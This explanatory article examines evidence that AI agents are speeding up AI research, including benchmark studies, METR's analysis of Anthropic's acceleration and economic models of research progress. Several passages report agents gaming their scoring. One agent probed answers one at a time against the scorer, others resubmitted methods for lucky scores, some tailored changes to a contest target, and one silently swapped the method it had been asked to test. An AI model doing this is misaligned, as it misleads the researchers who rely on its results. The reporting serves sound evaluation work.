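Anthropic runs the same fixed-goal test every time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

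If the original code took 52 minutes to run, Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes, the human researcher's 13 minutes and Mythos Preview's 1 minute. But the human's result took at most one working day, and a person with a month would presumably speed the code up by well over 4 times.

Anthropic warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A program that needlessly moves the same data back and forth might run 10 times faster after a single fix, but engineers probably removed such errors from a company's main training code long ago. Anthropic therefore puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with a person than on the size of the speedup. Claude went from slightly below the human result to far above it in eleven months.

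### Agents and people on the same budget

METR tested agents on code from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. People had already worked on the code for nearly two years. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. In an April note on the contest, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

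In a July note, METR (2026) used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for its first $1,000 and nothing after that, while each 1% costs $2,500 in human labour. The person catches up at $2,500, so that is the agent's horizon. Running the agent a second time wouldn't necessarily help, since it might find the same 1% again.

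To estimate the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours, much of it on ideas that failed, to set six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled these estimates up because they were lower than the contributors'. It estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

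METR then let six models work on a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the code again, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making the code about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

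These horizons depend a lot on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed cost in human labour of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes were tailored to the contest's exact target score. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the model's score was within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time in the contest but is little use to anyone training a different model.

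METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had a minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. METR's set-up may have understated the agents' value for money, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and many of them were probably unnecessary. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much. It did not test people and agents working together, which might produce better results than either alone.

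Anthropic and METR asked agents to speed up training code. The best speedup was 52 times in Anthropic's test and 1.5% in METR's. METR did not test Mythos Preview, which may explain some of the difference. But METR's agents started with NanoGPT code that people had already made about 33 times faster, with an estimated 1,650 hours of work. An agent may therefore be very useful for a researcher's rough new script but add little to training code that a team has tuned for years.

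### Choosing the method but not the goal

Agents can have much more freedom than this and still work towards a fixed score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and a larger model had to learn from its unreliable judgements.

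The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

Gap recovered = (P − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and P is the strong model's accuracy with the method being tested. If W were 60% and S were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would put P at 64.6%, and recovering 97% would put it at 79.4%.

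Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found. Their computing and model use cost about $18,000.

Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Wen and colleagues call the task "outcome-gradable". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agents chose the methods but people chose the problem and how to score it. People also gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

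The human result is a weak benchmark. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. They found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to work out correct answers by changing them one at a time and checking whether the score went up.

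Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on different problems. The best one also worked for judging answers to maths and coding questions, while the other worked for maths but not for code. They also adapted one of the agents' top-performing methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, and gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, since they tried only one way of drawing out the model's preferences. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

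A larger project followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten common faults out of small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

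This time the researchers did more to prevent narrow or dishonest solutions. They scored each method on three to five tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test from the agents, and on that test the agents' top method beat the original model for all ten faults. A monitor still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

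For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to come up with an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't work out why a first attempt failed and improve it, which is a large part of research. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the scores are noisy, luck probably inflated it.

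In a further experiment, the agents did no better when they started from the human ideas than when they chose their own direction. In the earlier project, by contrast, broad directions had helped. The newer model may need less guidance, or a specific idea may be less useful than a broad direction. Wen and colleagues had found that agents did much worse when they were committed in advance to specific ideas, though Claude had written those ideas.

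The study also includes one test close to a frontier developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

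That is an impressive result for less than three days, but it doesn't mean that an agent can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agent also tuned its solutions against the same audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covers only these ten faults.

### Research questions without a score

Peer review is the usual way to grade research that has no fixed score, and AI-written papers have passed it. In an experiment by the company Sakana, reviewers at a 2025 workshop scored one of three AI-written papers above the acceptance threshold. But peer review at AI conferences is unreliable. When NeurIPS, one of the largest, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce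 only the acceptances.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems with "shadow evaluations". They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. An agent tried to answer each question, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission.

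The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access and extra computing power for experiments. The authors rated one paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The agents could handle the engineering part of the work. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

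The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave them up. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. David Africa, one of the graders, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One also ran stronger follow-up experiments, but neither abandoned its approach and started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

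Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software to see whether a different agent would do better. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the one it chose. Its paper made no novel contribution either.

Two research questions are far too few to give a success rate. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had spent months on their papers, while the AI had six days. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan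 further tests with newer models.

Comparison with an earlier study suggests that AI has improved at the engineering part of research. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to produce four papers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models from 2025. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiments. For example, when a training run was too slow, the agent swapped the planned method for a simpler one and no longer tested the original idea. The fourth paper was accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Opus 4.8 completed the engineering for both of its questions, but these differed from the earlier study's questions, so the comparison is only rough. Poor choice of experiments was a problem in both studies.

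### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement on a smaller scale. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the human had proposed the better step.

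Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance alone could shift either figure by about 8 points.

Anthropic chose these moments because the human had made a poor choice, so a model could often win just by suggesting something different. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

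How a model would do across a whole project depends on how often people go astray. If w is the share of moments when they do, and every other moment is like those in the second set, the model's suggestion is better in this share of cases:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

If researchers go wrong a tenth of the time, the model's suggestion is better in about 24% of cases. For it to be better in half of cases, researchers would have to go wrong about 68% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, and it leaves out moments when the human's choice was neither strong nor poor.

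A model with these scores could still be useful as a second opinion. A researcher who asked for a suggestion at every step and could recognise the good ones would avoid many detours. But the judge in Anthropic's test knew how each session ended, which a researcher deciding whether to follow a suggestion would not.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests newer models are better at noticing when an approach isn't working, at least over a single step. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to keep making such decisions for six days, and a poor decision in the first few hours affected everything that followed.

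### Improvements that reached a released model

The clearest example of an AI system contributing research to a frontier model is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the ones that score best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the basic calculation in training. This made one important kernel, a small program that runs on the AI chips, 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

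Google Cloud gives the same two figures, as did Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, in an interview with VentureBeat. He called the 1% an "end-to-end" saving, meaning it applies to the whole training process. All of these accounts come from Google, so they confirm what the company claims but are not independent measurements.

Amdahl's law relates the two figures. If the kernel took 23% less time and this saved 1% of the total, the kernel accounted for about 1/23, or 4.3%, of training time. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only 4.3%. Likewise, if an agent made one part of a company's training code 52 times faster, the saving could not exceed that part's share of total training time.

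A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million. It also lets researchers train slightly more with the same chips, though it doesn't make them 1% faster at finding the next improvement. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve did speed up the work of optimising a kernel, from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

Later claims of this kind are harder to interpret. On a page that promotes AlphaEvolve to customers, Google Cloud says the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of its models. Klarna's code may have had much more room for improvement than Google's. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model called Luna, saving researchers weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this.

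The headline figures for such systems also leave out a lot of human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers first had to design the environment AlphaEvolve would work in. They then did a small run, investigated why the designs did worse on new data than on the data AlphaEvolve was optimising for, started a larger run and fixed the computing bottlenecks it caused.

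### From test results to real research

Success in a fixed-goal test is good evidence that agents can take over similar work, as long as the real work also has a score that people trust and can easily compute. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on such problems. If an agent takes them over, but the researcher needs 2 hours to set up the score and check the results, the same week's work takes 32 hours. That is a speedup of 1.25 times, however high the agent's scores are. Wen and colleagues expect designing such scores to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

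Scoring each attempt is more expensive at full scale. In the August study, 150 attempts of 30 minutes each took about 75 hours on one chip. METR notes that some changes to how a frontier model is trained may need millions of dollars of computing to show how well they work. At $1 million an attempt, 150 attempts would cost $150 million, so an agent would have to choose its experiments carefully, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. Developers can test ideas on small models first, but the weak-to-strong project shows that such results may not carry over.

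Researchers also disagree about how much the open-ended part matters. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the sort of work Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI research might speed up a great deal without agents that can handle open-ended questions, but say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on such questions. If Anthropic is right, the rejected papers matter less than the agents' success at engineering. But someone still has to decide what to scale up and which failures are worth fixing, and Anthropic says people remain better at this.

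Open-ended work is also harder to check. In the shadow evaluations, the graders had spent months on the same question and could see that the agents' conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. When a company gives an agent a new question, it has no grader who has already studied it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. If researchers have to repeat much of an agent's work to be sure of it, they lose much of the time the agent saved.

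Nearly all of these tests also compare agents with people working alone, whereas researchers at AI companies work with agents every day. METR says the ideal experiment would compare people with and without AI on the same optimisation problem, but that this is difficult to organise.

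## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models should improve faster than before. With a good measure of capability, researchers can check for this by plotting each model's score against its date and seeing whether the line has become steeper. This method doesn't require guessing how long work would have taken without AI, and it captures everything that happens between an engineer's code and the finished model.

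But the slope of the line depends on more than AI's help. The line can steepen because companies have found a better way to train models. Its slope can also stay the same if AI is helping a great deal but research is getting harder.

Small speedups also take a long time to show up. If scores were rising by 15 points a year and AI started to make progress 1.3 times as fast, the newest model would be about 1 point above the old trend after three months and 4.5 points above it after a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is about 7 points wide. A doubling would be much easier to see, because it would put models 15 points above the old trend after a year.

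### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, because any single benchmark soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a version with nearly 40 benchmarks. The index now covers more than 50, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress.

Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that took several benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, while model B has taken only the new test and scores 60%. Model A's results show that the new test is much harder, so Epoch can infer that B is well ahead of A and would do well on the old test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Scores can shift by a few points when Epoch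 adds new models and tests.

The ECI's arbitrary scale makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. If each ECI point represents less real improvement at higher scores, steady progress will look like an acceleration. If each point represents more, a real acceleration could look like a straight line.

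The scores that go into the index have problems too. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also says that the field needs better ways to make scores comparable across models.

### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. The earlier rate is less certain because the data go back to December 2021 and Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023.

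In a separate analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Epoch reports strong evidence of a speedup in three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. A pair of separate straight lines fitted these three better than the other candidates, including a curve that keeps getting steeper, which is what we would eventually expect if AI were speeding up its own development more and more.

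Epoch AI thinks reasoning models probably caused the speedup. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them largely with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI research assistants caused the change. The ECI began to rise faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, doubts that AI sped up researchers much before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came at least 18 months after the change. So the pace of progress can nearly double for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

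Coding agents then went from a novelty to writing most of the code at Anthropic, but frontier scores kept rising at much the same rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the next record in November 2026 with a score of 174, according to Globaia. That was a gain of 7 points in about two months, when the earlier rate would have produced 2 or 3. This could be the start of a faster trend, but new records have always come in uneven steps. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, and the long-run rate stayed at about 14 points a year.

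### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR first combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. One set has 66 small steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

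For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, then reads off the 50% horizon, the length at which the chance is 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. So a long 50% horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over tasks of that length without checking the results.

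Horizons tend to double at regular intervals, so a speedup appears as a shorter doubling time. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Horizons grew tenfold in the first 21 months, doubling about every 6 months, and 18-fold in the next 14 months, doubling about every 3.4 months.

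Other estimates also show an acceleration, but its size varies. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the trend, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months historically. After two years at the faster rate, horizons would be about ten times longer than at the historical rate. Epoch found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. With so few record-setting models, the estimate depends a lot on which ones the analyst includes and when the new trend is assumed to begin.

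The measure also became unreliable in 2026, when AI's own contribution should have been largest. By April the best model had a horizon of about 17 hours, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in January METR had already increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can't easily distinguish 20 hours from 40, so a doubling of the pace could go unnoticed.

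The tasks are mostly software engineering, chosen because success is clear and agents can check their own work. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so horizons may have grown faster than models' ability to do research whose results are hard to check.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

Computing power, staff and spending at AI companies have all grown while AI has taken over more of the work. That growth helps explain why models keep improving, but it doesn't necessarily explain why they improve faster. Suppose a company uses five times as much training compute each year, and its models gain 15 points a year as a result. If compute keeps growing at the same rate but the models start to gain 30 points, something else must have changed.

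A new training method can produce this kind of change, particularly if companies use little compute on it at first. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for reinforcement learning and 100 for the rest of training. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold takes 9 more units, which hardly affects the total. The next tenfold increase takes 90 more, and the one after that takes 900. Progress may be fast while scaling up the method takes little extra compute, and slow down when it takes a lot. Popst thinks this could explain the recent acceleration, and *METR Time Horizons* considers a similar case in which the doubling time is back to 7 months by 2027.

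The same post discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the main driver has been inference scaling, which means spending more computing power each time a model answers. That boost would also fade as the extra computing became expensive. If either explanation is right, the trend could steepen and then flatten again without AI having contributed much to the research.

An investigator can't distinguish these explanations from AI assistance using public benchmark scores. That would require a company's records of how much compute it used and which training methods it changed, and when.

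### The trend inside Anthropic

By spring 2026 there were signs that Anthropic in particular was speeding up. It had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this might be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell.

METR's investigation at Anthropic later that year provided much better data. METR used the company's own version of the ECI and included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks,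 but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

This result surprised many people, including METR's team. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, gives METR's reasons for doubt. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a company would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up this much.

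The finding depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. Zvi believes that progress is accelerating, but accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

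The choice of comparison matters even more. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since caught up. Suppose the best model improves by 15 points a year, and one company starts the year 8 points behind and finishes level. That company gains 23 points, about 1.5 times the frontier's gain, even though the frontier has not sped up. If Anthropic did catch up this way, 1.4 is closer to the frontier's true acceleration.

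METR's other explanation is that Anthropic's rivals tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks than Anthropic did. If so, those models' early scores would be too high, the rise since then would look too small, and 1.4 would be an underestimate. The first explanation seems at least as natural, because it requires no assumption about how other companies trained their models. It would also help explain why Epoch's frontier rose steadily from August 2025 to September 2026 while Anthropic's own line steepened.

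METR gives other reasons it could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is, and the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

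### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which is consistent with Claude having led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026.

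The length of the acceleration is weaker evidence that AI caused a large share of it than it seems. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but can't explain why it has lasted so long. If Popst is right about the timing, though, the 2024 speedup lasted 18 months before coding agents could have contributed much, so one change in how companies train their models can raise the pace for longer than the single year in METR's comparison. METR's estimate also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

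We can turn the 80% into a research multiplier by assuming that AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If AI instead accounts for 80% of the extra pace, the multiplier is 1.8. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also puts AI's effect at about 1.7 based on METR's figures.

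The table applies the first method to METR's central estimate and to both ends of its range. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, so the 50% column uses roughly the lowest share consistent with that view.

| Overall acceleration | AI alone, if its share is 50% | If its share is 80% | If its share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

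These numbers come closer to measuring a research multiplier than any count of code or agents. But they depend on one organisation's judgement of how much progress would have slowed without AI. They also compare Anthropic with its own past, when its staff and compute were different.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic considers acceleration dramatic if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. According to Rodriguez, by the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

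For Mythos Preview, the company calculated a multiplier below 2 from its staff poll. The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card instead measures how much the trend in benchmark scores has steepened. The poll method isolates AI's effect but relies on what staff say about themselves, while the benchmark method uses measured scores but includes every other cause of faster progress.

Anthropic maintained through the summer of 2026 that it had not crossed the threshold. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. Zvi reports that in September the system card for Claude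 Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

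METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that they seemed to have already crossed it.

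Part of the disagreement may be about which acceleration counts toward the threshold. If only the acceleration that AI causes counts, METR's central figures put Anthropic at about 1.7 or 1.8, slightly below the threshold. If all acceleration counts, Anthropic is at the threshold. Neither side's data are precise enough to settle this, because the confidence interval for the benchmark trend alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

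For most purposes, it hardly matters whether Anthropic has reached the factor-of-2 threshold. A company that progresses 1.5 times as fast as before makes 18 months of progress in a year. At 1.9 times it makes almost 23 months, compared with 24 at the threshold. The statement that Anthropic had not reached a factor of 2 was therefore compatible with AI having either a very large or a fairly small effect on its research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat.

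### A single jump or a continuing acceleration

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress. According to Brinsa, he warned in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI does more and more of the work of creating its successors, and he asked AI companies to slow down. His claim carries more weight than the public trend alone would give it because he could see Anthropic's internal scores. METR's report, published two months later, supports his view that progress has sped up and that AI is a major cause.

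The technology writer Ramez Naam disagreed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, citing OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he read as flat. METR's report weakens this objection less than it would weaken one based on benchmark scores, because METR found the acceleration at a different company and on well-specified tasks, and says it is less sure how far it extends to broader, vaguer ones. Models could improve twice as fast at problems with checkable answers while their ability to carry out a real research project improves much more slowly.

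Even if the acceleration is real, it may not continue. Globaia cites an analysis by Norman, Landes and Waterman, who point out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They suggest the jump could have come from one bigger training run, with a true speedup of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR found that compute did not grow unusually fast, which counts against this explanation, but outsiders can't examine the data behind that finding.

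Later models should eventually show which reading is right. After a single jump, the rate at which Anthropic's scores rise would stay at about 29 points a year or fall back towards its old level, whereas a feedback loop would push it higher. But if the rate rose to 35 points a year, the newest model would score only 3 points higher after six months than it would have at 29, which is well within the uncertainty of a single score.

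## How faster researchers would change the pace of progress

If AI doubled what every researcher at a company produced, the company's models wouldn't necessarily improve twice as fast, and any gain might not last. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, each discovery tends to be harder than the last, and AI agents may soon run out of improvements they can find. Economists have modelled these limits and tried to work out when AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration.

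### Ideas get harder to find

AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains. Two examples in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Once a developer has made these improvements, it has to look for harder ones.

Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it concerns algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The growth rate of efficiency depends on current research effort, R, and on the efficiency already achieved, A:

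growth rate of efficiency = constant × R^λ / A^β

Here λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

In the simplest case, λ and β are both 1, and efficiency is proportional to all the research done so far. A hypothetical company has done 100 units of research, and its growing staff and compute triple that total every year. AI then doubles the productivity of all its later research.

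| | Total research without AI | Total research with AI | Growth in efficiency that year without AI | Growth with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 500 | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| Year 2 | 900 | 1,700 | 3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Year 3 | 2,700 | 5,300 | 3-fold | 3.1-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows about 1.5 times as fast as before in the first year, but only 1.04 times as fast in the third. The company keeps its gain and ends up with twice the efficiency it would otherwise have had, which equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate. But the pace would stay higher only if AI kept increasing researchers' productivity.

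### Whether labour can replace experiments

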